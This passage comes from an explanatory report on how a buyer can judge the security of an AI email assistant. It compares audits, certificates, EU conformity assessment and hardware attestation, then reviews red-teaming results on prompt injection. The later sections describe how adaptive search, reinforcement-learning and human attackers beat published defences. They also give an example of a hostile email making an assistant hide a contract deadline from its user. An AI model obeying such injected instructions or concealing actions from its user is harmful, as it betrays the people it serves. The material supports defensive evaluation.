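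The certificate does not mean that every control has withstood an attack. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six domains: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The standard covers prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, the risks that matter most for the Contracts folder. Zeltser warns that some safety and society controls call for judgement and that documentation alone can satisfy them. The buyer should ask the vendor for a list showing, for each control, whether AIUC attacked the agent, the auditor inspected the system, or the vendor supplied a document.

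The number of prompts is also hard to interpret without a result, and neither audit firm gives a pass mark or a success rate in its announcement. If AIUC sent 2,000 separate prompts and two worked, the success rate would be 1 in 1,000. That would be too high for the earlier claim about the Contracts folder, where the attacker can send 200 emails. The buyer needs to know how many attempts succeeded and what counted as an attempt.

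Quarterly tests suit a product that changes often, but if the vendor switches to a new model the day after a test, up to three months can pass before AIUC attacks the new version. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data connections the certificate covers. The vendor could submit a version of the assistant that only drafts replies, then sell one that sends them. A certificate for "the assistant" that does not list tools and model versions may not cover the product the buyer will use.

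AIUC also has several interests in the outcome, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose income from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if certified agents failed. That gives them a reason to test properly, but only for agents they also insure and failures that lead to claims. An insurer can also make up for a weak test by charging a higher premium, but this doesn't help a customer whose contracts have leaked.

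The AICPA has formed a partnership with AIUC. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two bodies describe their joint offering of October 2026 as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining the two existing examinations. Together, these would give a buyer evidence about the vendor's practices over a period and evidence from attacks on its agent, while either examination alone would supply only one of these. The buyer would still have to check that both examinations covered the same product.

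### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The documents described so far are voluntary unless a customer requires them. The EU requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems sold there, and providers carry out many of these assessments themselves, without an outside assessor.

The provider of a tool that screens job applicants' CVs assesses the tool itself, under Article 43 and Annex VI of the EU AI Act. It checks that its quality management system meets the requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies with the Act, and checks that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Nobody outside the company has to look at the tool before it goes on sale, although the authorities can demand the documentation later. The documentation must include signed and dated test reports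 and a description of the cybersecurity measures. The procedure does not prescribe an adversarial test, so the provider decides what evidence is enough to show that the tool is resilient.

Some systems need an outside assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for this work. These include certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards and chooses to assess itself. AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow the procedure for that kind of product, which often involves a notified body too. For biometric systems, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can require more tests, and must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. The assessment may therefore include attacks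 on the system, but a buyer cannot tell from the certificate alone whether it did.

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. The standard meant for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, prEN 18282, is a draft (marked by the "pr"). Engineers can use it as guidance, but following it does not create the presumption. Until a final version is listed, the provider of the CV tool has to decide for itself what "resilient" means and assess its tool against that definition.

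The high-risk rules apply from December 2027 to systems like the CV tool and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products, and providers have until then to complete the assessment. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system goes on learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A new version of a rented model may count, depending on what it changes, and the provider is the first to judge whether it does.

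### Hardware attestation

Unlike the signed attestations above, hardware attestation comes from a chip rather than a person. The chip, inside a server, produces a cryptographic proof of which software the server has loaded. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors with this feature. The proof can show whether the assistant in use today is the same version that testers attacked in March, which is hard to establish from an annual audit.

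The proof works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the testers attack release 4.2 of the assistant, they record its fingerprint in their report. The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from every bit of the software.
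3. When the vendor's server starts, it computes the hash of each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running fingerprint. If $c_k$ is the piece number $k$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two numbers end to end, the running fingerprint is

$$m_k = H\big(m_{k-1}\,\|\,H(c_k)\big)$$

   A change of one character in any piece changes the final fingerprint.

4. The buyer's computer sends the server a new random number. The chip signs a message that contains this number and the final fingerprint.
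5. The buyer's computer checks the signature with the public key. It checks the random number to make sure that the message is not an old recording. Then it compares the fingerprint with the one in the test report.
6. The signed message can also include the key for the encrypted connection. The buyer then knows that his mail is going to the server that gave the proof, and not to a different one behind it.

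If everything matches, the server has loaded the version that the testers attacked, and the buyer doesn't have to take the vendor's word about which release is running. The proof fails if someone has extracted the chip's secret key or broken its protections, so the buyer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cryptography.

The proof cannot show that this release resists attack, because the fingerprint depends on the software's bits and not on how the software behaves. Release 4.2 has the same fingerprint whether it ignores every hostile email or obeys every one. The likelihood ratio is therefore

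$$\frac{P(\text{matching fingerprint}\mid\text{release 4.2 is insecure})}{P(\text{matching fingerprint}\mid\text{release 4.2 is secure})}=1$$

and the match gives no reason to think the release more secure than before. What it does is let the buyer apply an existing test result to the running system. If 1 in 20 attacks succeeded in the test, he can expect about 1 in 20 similar attacks to succeed now, provided that the other conditions are also the same. If nobody has tested the release, the match shows only that an untested release is running.

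The fingerprint covers only what the server measured. If the assistant reads its standing instructions and temperature from a database after starting, the vendor can change them without changing the fingerprint. The vendor can prevent this by building them into the measured files. If the vendor rents its model, the proof from its own server covers the program that forwards requests to the model but not the model itself, so the buyer would need a second proof from the company that runs the model. The inbox and the assistant's answers will vary even if the software is identical.

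### The documents compared

Before relying on several documents together, the buyer should compare their scopes. A SOC 2 report might cover the vendor's cloud platform during 2025, an AIUC-1 certificate might cover release 4.0 of the assistant without the ability to send mail, and a hardware proof might cover release 4.2. All three could be accurate even if none included an attack on the product the buyer is about to install. The last column of the table gives the strongest conclusion each document supports on its own, assuming it is genuine and the signer did the work instead of filling in a template.

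| Document | Who signs | What the signer looks at | Period | Does anyone attack the product? | Strongest sentence a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US secure-software form | An executive of the maker | The maker's development practices | Date of signing; binding until the maker reports a change | Not required | "To this executive's knowledge, the company follows the listed practices." |
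| SOC 2 Type I | Independent accountant | Design of the vendor's controls | One date | Not by the auditor | "On that date, the controls were suitably designed to meet the chosen criteria." |
| SOC 2 Type II | Independent accountant | Design and working of the controls | Usually 12 months | Not by the auditor | "The controls also worked during that period, apart from the listed exceptions." |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certification body | Management of information security | Three years, with yearly audits | Not by the auditor | "Within the stated scope, the organisation manages security as the standard requires." |
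| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | Management of AI | Three years, with yearly audits | Not by the auditor | "Within the stated scope, the organisation manages its AI as the standard requires." |
| STAR for AI | The company at Level 1; an outside body as well at Level 2 | Controls in the AI Controls Matrix | Depends on the level | The matrix's auditors check that red teaming takes place | "The company reports these controls", and at Level 2 "an outside body has made an assessment." |
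| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with evidence from an audit firm | The agent's code, settings and logs, and its behaviour under attack | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | Yes, but not for every control | "This version of the agent met AIUC's requirements, including its attack tests, at the last audit." |
| EU declaration after self-assessment | The provider | Its own quality system and technical documentation | Until a substantial modification | The provider decides | "The provider has judged that its system meets the Act's requirements." |
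| EU certificate after outside assessment | Notified body | The same, plus any further tests | Limited term, renewable | Sometimes | "An outside body has judged that the system meets the requirements it assessed." |
| Hardware attestation | A chip, with a key from its manufacturer | The fingerprint of the loaded software | Since the server last started | No | "This server loaded exactly this software." |

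## How reliable attestations have proved

If every vendor that bids for the buyer's contract holds a SOC 2 report, the report can't help him choose between them, even if all the auditors did honest work. A certificate is evidence of security only if secure vendors obtain it more often than insecure ones do. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

$$\frac{P(\text{certificate}\mid\text{insecure vendor})}{P(\text{certificate}\mid\text{secure vendor})}$$

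The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the certificate should reassure the buyer. Above 1, it is a warning.

In this example with invented rates, 100 vendors sell email assistants. Forty of the vendors are insecure, meaning strangers can get contracts out of their assistants by email more often than the buyer can tolerate. If 90% of the secure vendors and 60% of the insecure ones obtain a certificate, 54 secure and 24 insecure vendors hold it. A buyer who picks a certified vendor at random then has a 31% chance (24 in 78) of getting an insecure one, compared with 40% if he ignores certificates. The table shows how this changes if the certificate is easier or harder for insecure vendors to get.

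| Insecure vendors that obtain it | Secure vendors that obtain it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a certified vendor is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 7% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 40% |
| 100% | 90% | 1.11 | 43% |

When most vendors have a certificate, its absence can tell the buyer more than its presence. In the 60% case, 22 vendors have no certificate and 16 of those are insecure, or 73%. (A real buyer should conclude less from a missing certificate, because a young company may simply not have had the time or money.)

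The ratio also depends on the question. A SOC 2 auditor checks whether former employees have lost their access, so a vendor that neglects this should find it harder to get a good report. The auditor doesn't send hostile emails, so the ratio is probably close to 1 when the question is whether a stranger can steal a contract.

### Who chooses the auditor

The vendor chooses and pays the auditor, while the buyer, who relies on the result, usually has no say. A vendor in a hurry to close a sale benefits from an auditor who asks few questions, and an auditor who reports many exceptions may lose the client to a more lenient firm. If insecure vendors seek out lenient auditors, a certificate can become weak evidence that its holder is insecure. Auditors also have reasons to be strict. They can lose their licences, injured parties can sue them, and a report that buyers reject is of no use to the client.

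Dozens of software companies now sell tools that gather evidence for a SOC 2 examination, and some promise results in weeks or even hours, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy (February 2026). Most of these companies are not accounting firms and can't sign a report, so some refer their customers to a network of firms that can. An auditor in such a network has to please the software company as well as the client. In *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026), the AICPA's ethics staff warn that such business arrangements can raise "significant threats" to compliance with the profession's code of conduct.

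The magazine's sources complain of fee pressure, unrealistic deadlines and boilerplate. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, says any five of the template reports differ only in the client's logo. Another worry is that a rushed auditor relies on inquiry, which means asking the client whether a control works and writing down the answer. The people quoted mostly work for established firms that lose business to cheaper ones, and the article gives no count of poor reports. The sources also concede that the tools have advantages. A tool that reads settings directly from a client's systems gives the auditor better evidence than a folder of screenshots that the client selected.

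### The Delve affair

About six weeks after that article, a group of anonymous customers accused one of these software companies of faking the whole process. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold help with SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and other frameworks, and promised to finish in days. In December 2025, hundreds of its customers were told by email that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to the public. In *Delve*, an article on the newsletter site Substack, DeepDelver (2026) analysed the files.

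By the group's count, the leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type II. The same sentence about an endpoint security tool appeared in 493 of the 494, in the section where a company describes its own system. Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. All 259 Type II reports listed the same tests and results. They all stated, with the same verb missing, that the auditor could not test the control on security incidents because there had been none. They also all stated that no customer had left during the period and that there had been no significant changes in key staff. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the client had supplied a signature or a description of the company.

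Beyond copied text, DeepDelver alleges that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, marked security tasks as complete for employees who had done nothing, and relied on audit firms that signed whatever it sent them. The writer, who worked for a Delve customer, has some first-hand knowledge but is not a neutral witness. In the same article, the writer admits that their company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when those policies led to false answers to its own customers' security questions.

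Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company doesn't issue reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. It attributes the shared wording to standard sets of controls and templates that the auditors provide, and says the pre-filled minutes and forms are starting points for customers to correct. Delve's chief executive had earlier told customers that the leaked files were drafts and that their audit reports remained valid. In a later announcement, Delve offered customers a free second audit and a free penetration test, and promised to label its templates more clearly as guidance.

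Part of this defence is reasonable. If hundreds of small companies adopt the same list of controls, their reports will describe those controls in the same words, so the 493 matching sentences are weak evidence of fraud. Identical results are harder to explain. Suppose that each company had a 90% chance of losing no customer in the roughly three months that a report covered, and that the companies were independent of each other. The probability that all 259 would keep every customer is

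$$0.9^{259}\approx 0.0000000000014$$

or about one in 700 billion. Someone must have written that result without looking at each company. But both sides call the files drafts, and by Delve's account customers receive a draft before the auditors test the controls. The results might then have been placeholders which the auditors were supposed to replace. The dispute therefore turns on whether they did replace them, and the way to find out is to compare the signed reports with the auditors' own working papers.

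Official bodies have established much less than the headlines suggest. In an undated notice, the AICPA says it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It says it would take action against members who had broken professional standards and refer unlicensed firms to the state authorities, but it makes no finding. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by a company that sells whistleblowing software, lists a class action of 21 April 2026 in a federal court in California that names Delve, though a complaint is only an allegation. According to the same post, the start-up investor Y Combinator dropped Delve in early April, which was a business decision rather than a ruling on the facts. Delve's founders said in a video that a "malicious actor" had become a customer under false pretences and taken company data,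 but even if that is true, it doesn't show that the compliance reports were sound.

Three Delve customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. That suggests they had lost confidence in Delve, but it doesn't show that their reports were false. Another customer, Scape, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and operate independently of Delve. Scape may well be right, since a company can be secure even if its report is worthless. A worthless report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the buyer's estimate of the company's security unchanged.

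Nobody knows how common such practices are. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary for companies that rely on SOC 2 reports, says they are probably not the norm but that there is no way to tell.

### How the accountants check each other

Accounting firms that examine clients in the United States undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work. A reviewer who opens only one SOC 2 file may miss a copied report, because it can look fine by itself. In May 2026 the AICPA therefore sent its reviewers new instructions, which the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* summarises. Under these instructions, a single file is often not enough. The reviewer should ask how the firm uses outside platforms and whether it could have done the work in the time it took. If the answers raise doubts, the reviewer should select several engagements,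 often about five, from different partners, and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports.

If the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical across clients, the work does not meet professional standards and the reviewer should class it as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to revise its quality controls or pay an outsider to review completed reports. From June 2026, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of reviews at firms with SOC 2 clients early in each review. Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, said that some firms rely too heavily on the platforms "without applying the professional judgment required by our standards". The profession's own body has thus acknowledged the problem, though his comment isn't a finding about Delve or any named auditor.

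A buyer can use some of the same methods. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) collected 24,041 openly available peer review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 examinations. The buyer can look up the vendor's auditor in these records, and ask how many examinations the firm signs each year and how many qualified people it employs. A large company that holds reports from dozens of suppliers can also compare those by the same auditor. If they record no incidents, lost customers or changes of manager at any of the suppliers, the auditor probably didn't check for them.

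### Are certified companies safer?

The best-known study of the question found the opposite for one widely used seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that didn't. To judge the sites he used data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites automatically for such things as spam and unwanted software. It rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Since few sites had the seal, the second figure is close to the rate for all sites, and the likelihood ratio comes to about

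$$\frac{0.054/0.946}{0.025/0.975}\approx 2.2$$

A careful visitor should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A lax certificate attracts the companies that most need to look trustworthy, because they can get it without changing what they do. He also compared only complex commercial sites, because big commercial sites that ask for personal details and offer downloads have both more use for a seal and more ways to misbehave. Within that group, sites with the seal were still less trustworthy. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its sites were slightly more trustworthy than average. The effort a certifier puts into checking therefore seems to matter a good deal.

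The evidence on Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is more favourable. Certified organisations must have five basic technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access, and protection against malware. At the lower level, an assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire, and at the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests its systems. The UK government has reported that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims.

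This large difference is encouraging, but some of it probably has causes other than certification. Organisations that apply for a certificate may already be more careful than others, and would have had fewer claims anyway. Small British organisations that certify can receive insurance as part of the scheme, so insured companies with and without a certificate may differ in size and cover. Claims also leave out incidents that nobody noticed or that cost less than the policy's excess. A fairer test would follow similar companies before and after certification, or offer the certificate free to a random half of them.

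Neither result transfers easily to an AI assistant. TRUSTe's seal covered how websites treated personal data about twenty years ago. The Cyber Essentials controls stop common attacks on computers and accounts, but none of the five stops a model from following instructions in a stranger's email. In both cases, the certificate was more informative when it required specific things and somebody checked them. On that reasoning, a buyer should give more weight to a certificate that requires someone to attack the assistant than to one that covers only the maker's management.

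### A certified product that attackers compromised

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software send requests to many language models through one interface. Strike Graph's *The Mercor breach exposed Silicon Valley's fragile AI supply chain* reports that LiteLLM's maker held a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, both obtained through Delve. (Strike Graph competes with Delve in selling compliance software.) In March 2026 somebody published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. According to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*, the project said that an attacker may have taken over a user's PyPI account and used it to distribute the code.

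One of the companies affected was Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI models. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, puts the stolen data at about four terabytes, including interview recordings, identity documents and Social Security numbers. These details come from the complaint and press reports it cites. According to ComplianceHub, another federal suit names Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants.

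An attack like the one on LiteLLM can happen to a company whose auditor did everything properly. A Type II report covers a past period, and an attacker can steal a password the week after it ends. The account used in the attack may also have been outside the system that the report described. Even within that system, auditors check samples and aim for reasonable assurance, not certainty. LiteLLM's auditor may still have missed something, and the dispute about Delve is a reason to check. Whether he erred depends on what the report stated about the accounts that could publish new versions. If it stated that every such account needed a second proof of identity at login, and he had seen no evidence of this, he was at fault. If it didn't mention those accounts, the report wasn't false, but its scope was too narrow for anyone who installs LiteLLM.

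A single breach is also weak evidence about certificates in general. In the strictest row of the table above, where the certificate is very good evidence, 4 of the 58 certified vendors are still insecure. Attackers will eventually breach some of them, and each breach will make the certifier look bad. Judging the certificate requires comparing how often certified companies are breached with how often similar uncertified companies are.

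The auditor is even less likely to be at fault when the attack is a prompt injection. If a hostile email makes a SOC 2-audited assistant leak a contract, the attack probably doesn't contradict anything in the report, because the auditor never gave an opinion on how the model responds to email.

### What documents can show that attacks cannot

The LiteLLM case is also a reason to use documents as evidence. If Mercor had hired testers to send hostile prompts to its own product for a month, they would not have learned who could publish a new version of a component that another organisation maintained. An auditor with a list of the accounts that could do so, and their login settings, might have spotted the weakness in an afternoon.

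The same is true of much that the buyer of an email assistant cares about. If any engineer at the vendor can copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) to a laptop, a thief who gets hold of the copy can practise attacks in private indefinitely. Testing the assistant with hostile emails doesn't show who has that access, but the vendor's access records do. Such tests also don't show whether someone is on duty when the assistant starts sending files out at three in the morning, whether that person has authority to shut it down, or how soon the vendor would tell its customers. An auditor can look for the duty roster, the written procedure, and the record of the last real incident or drill. A Type II report also covers months, while a test attack takes place on particular days, so the report can catch a vendor that behaves well only when it expects to be checked.

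Signed statements also have legal force. The US form for software suppliers warned executives that a wilfully false statement might be a crime, and a private buyer can write an attestation into the contract and sue if it is false. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that under the institute's code an accountant can be liable for false claims that a third party makes on the accountant's behalf, although someone would have to show that the accountant endorsed them. A failed attack creates no such liability. But the threat of a lawsuit deters false statements only if the signer expects someone to check. Liability may also fall on the wrong company. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if certificates prove to be flawed, the businesses that relied on them may be liable.

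Documents are most useful to buyers who follow them up. In DeepDelver's account, many large customers never opened the writer's SOC 2 report and just ticked a box. The company's paperwork mentioned a penetration test, a claim specific enough to check. A few customers asked to see the test and learned that there had been only an automated scan. The company lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work.

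## Choosing how strong the test attacker should be

Suppose a tester writes to the email assistant from an outside account and receives the dummy contract. He sends the same email nine more times and receives the contract five more times. The buyer now knows that a stranger can get a file out of this assistant by email, which no certificate or signed statement could have shown. The vendor can't reply that its controls would have prevented the attack, because the mail filter and the access rules were running during the test.

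A successful attack also shows what the attacker gains, provided the tester carries it through to the harm that the claim rules out. Getting a model to write a forbidden word proves much less than getting it to leak a contract. It also matters whether anyone would notice the attack. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, most attacks had to make an AI agent do something harmful and leave no trace of it in the agent's answer to its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an employee asks an assistant for his urgent emails. A hostile email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary, which looks ordinary, so the employee misses the deadline.

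The attack should be reproducible, because an engineer can hardly fix a weakness he can't trigger, but it needn't work every time. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again even on the more robust Claude and GPT models. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an alleged jailbreak with a narrow use in hacking led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its launch. Because a single report can have such large consequences, a tester should record the version, the settings and the number of tries so that someone else can repeat the attack.

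One successful attack doesn't show how many other weaknesses the assistant has, or how hard they are to find. How serious the success is depends on the attacker's skill. If a beginner gets the contract out with an attack he found online, the assistant is poorly protected. If a team of specialists needs three weeks, it may be secure enough for most companies. If no attack succeeds, that is strong evidence of security when specialists were trying, but very weak evidence when a beginner was.

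### Four kinds of test attacker

The cheapest test attacker is a static test set, a fixed list of attacks written before the system under test was built or changed. The other options use adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. A program can do this automatically, usually with a second language model that writes an attack, checks the result and tries again. Human experts do the same by hand, often with their own software. In a public competition, anyone can attack the system, and the organiser pays prizes for successful attacks.

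| Test attacker | Access needed | Cost | What it means if no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test set | Someone must be able to send inputs and see the results | Low, mostly computing time | The system resists these particular attacks, and its developer may have trained it on them |
| Automated adaptive search | Many tries at the system, with feedback after each; some methods need the model's weights | Tens to hundreds of tries per target; a wide search can cost thousands of dollars | This program found nothing within its budget, but a person still might |
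| Human experts | A working copy, preferably with a description of its defences | Hours to weeks of skilled labour | People with this skill found nothing in this time |
| Public competition | A copy that strangers can safely attack, with automatic scoring | Recent prize pools of $20,000 to $172,000, plus the cost of running it | Hundreds of people of mixed ability found nothing |

It makes sense to try the cheap attackers first and use the expensive ones only if the cheap ones fail. If an old list of attacks extracts the contract, the buyer can send the assistant back without paying an expert.

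### Why fixed lists flatter a system

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, includes both static and adaptive tests of Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. In the static test, Reflection planted one fixed message in emails and other material that the model would read while doing a task. The message was written as if it came from the user and asked for something harmful, such as forwarding a security code to an outsider. It worked in 3.1% of 949 attempts. After Reflection added a short instruction to ignore commands in such material, the rate fell to 0.3%. For two rival models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, the rate was 0.0% without the instruction.

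Reflection states that the test behind the 0.0% result measures resistance to one fixed attack, not to attackers who adapt, and warns against taking the result to mean "safe". It also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, a program trained on many attack strategies, including some from Gray Swan's competitions. Shade could make up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Individual prompt injection attempts seldom worked, but in most scenarios at least one did, and a thief who wants one contract needs only one email to work. The two tests ran Beam inside different software, so the attacker's persistence may not explain the whole difference in results.

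Reflection found a similar pattern when it tested whether models would help a malicious user. The static version started 13 models partway through a task, at fixed points where the next step was harmful. Eight of them, including Beam, took that step 0.0% of the time. In the adaptive version, another language model played the user, starting with a legitimate request and adjusting its approach to the answers for up to 15 turns. The same eight models gave harmful help in 4.4% to 37.0% of these conversations. Part of the rise comes from stricter scoring, since a single step towards the harmful goal could count as a failure even if the model later refused. Even so, the adaptive test found large differences between models that had all scored the same on the static test.

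This gap is wider for newer and better-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models stopped nearly all the attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks came from programs that revised their attempts. Developers can train a model on any published attack, so a published list of attacks soon loses value as a test.

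Fixed lists are still useful for checking updates. After the vendor changes the model, the tester can rerun the same list to see whether anything has got worse. It helps to use attacks that have succeeded against a robust model. Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks from its competition on 15 models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5, so a tester who collects attacks from weak models will learn little about a strong one.

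### Twelve published defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, is the most thorough comparison of static and adaptive attacks. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting the attacks to each one. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

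The defences used four different ideas. Some changed the instructions to the model, for example by marking which text it should trust. Some trained the model on examples of attacks. Others put a filter in front of the model to catch hostile text, or set a hidden check that an attacker was not supposed to know about. Three of the results show how large the change was:

- Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text, let through as few as 1% of the static attacks. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.
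- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported rate of 2%. Under adaptive search the rate was 96%.
- MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions. Search beat it 76% of the time on one model, and 95% of the time when the attacking program knew how MELON worked.

All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes an input, scores how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising attempts so far and uses them to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues used four types of attacker, which go through this loop in different ways:

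- A gradient-based attacker uses the model's weights to calculate which changes in wording would make the desired answer more likely. This needs full access to the model, and the researchers still consider it unreliable for text.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that receives a reward when its attempts score well, and so gets better at attacking this particular defence. It needs to see only the system's responses, though scores from inside the model help.
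- A search attacker keeps a pool of good attempts and has a language model rewrite them. The researchers allowed it 800 tries per scenario.
- Human attackers read the response and think of something else. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and between them they beat every challenge.

When the search attacker succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. The claim about the Contracts folder allows the attacker 200 emails, so he could run much of such a search on the real assistant even without a copy to practise on.

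People did better than the search program, mainly because there were so many of them. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The program also had only one run per scenario, whereas up to several hundred people tried each scenario, all starting afresh with their own ideas. A buyer who can afford only one expert should therefore not expect that expert to do as well as a large group.

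Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much trouble it causes attackers. This follows a security convention, dating back to the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A good cipher remains secure under this assumption because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. The researchers argue that a defence deserves less trust than such a cipher if a cluster of graphics processors (the chips that run AI models) can break it in 24 hours.

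That reasoning suits someone who publishes a defence for anyone to use. It is less convincing for a company whose contracts would be worth a few hundred dollars to a thief, since a day on such a cluster might cost more than that. The results are also less uniform than the headline figure. Against GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no added defence and in 47% with Spotlighting, so the defence may have helped there, though the researchers believe that more runs would raise the figure. They did not test designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against such designs.

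### What the public competitions measured

Gray Swan's competition tested models on a much larger scale, in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts across 41 scenarios and 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

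At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who sent 200 independent emails would have a 63% chance of at least one working, and the assistant would fail the claim about the Contracts folder by a wide margin. The competition's rate doesn't carry over directly to a real assistant, though, because some differences between the two settings would raise the rate and others would lower it.

Participants had advantages that a stranger usually lacks. They could see the whole conversation up to where their text would appear, they knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and they could watch its response. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single-turn attack. But participants couldn't carry an attack over several exchanges, as someone who corresponds with a company can. The organisers also asked model providers to switch off the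 filters they normally run around their models, so the figures apply to the models alone, not to finished products.

Effort was also uneven. Participants could switch between models and scenarios as they liked, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 received 12,000. However, the organisers hid the models' names, most models drew between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the attack success rate against a model showed no clear relation to how many people had attacked it. The broad ranking is therefore probably sound, but small differences between models may mean nothing. The competition that Nasr and colleagues ran suggests how noisy such comparisons can be. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% worked with it. This is probably because the people who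 attacked the two versions differed in skill or had learned different things beforehand, rather than because the filter made the model weaker.

The number of successes against each Gray Swan target grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The growth did not level off, as it would have if each model had a few weaknesses that stopped working after somebody used them. This doesn't show that people kept discovering new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could reword a successful attack and score again. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Because successes rose with attempts, a count of successes can't be interpreted without the number of attempts. A vendor that reports only three successful attacks may have tested very little.

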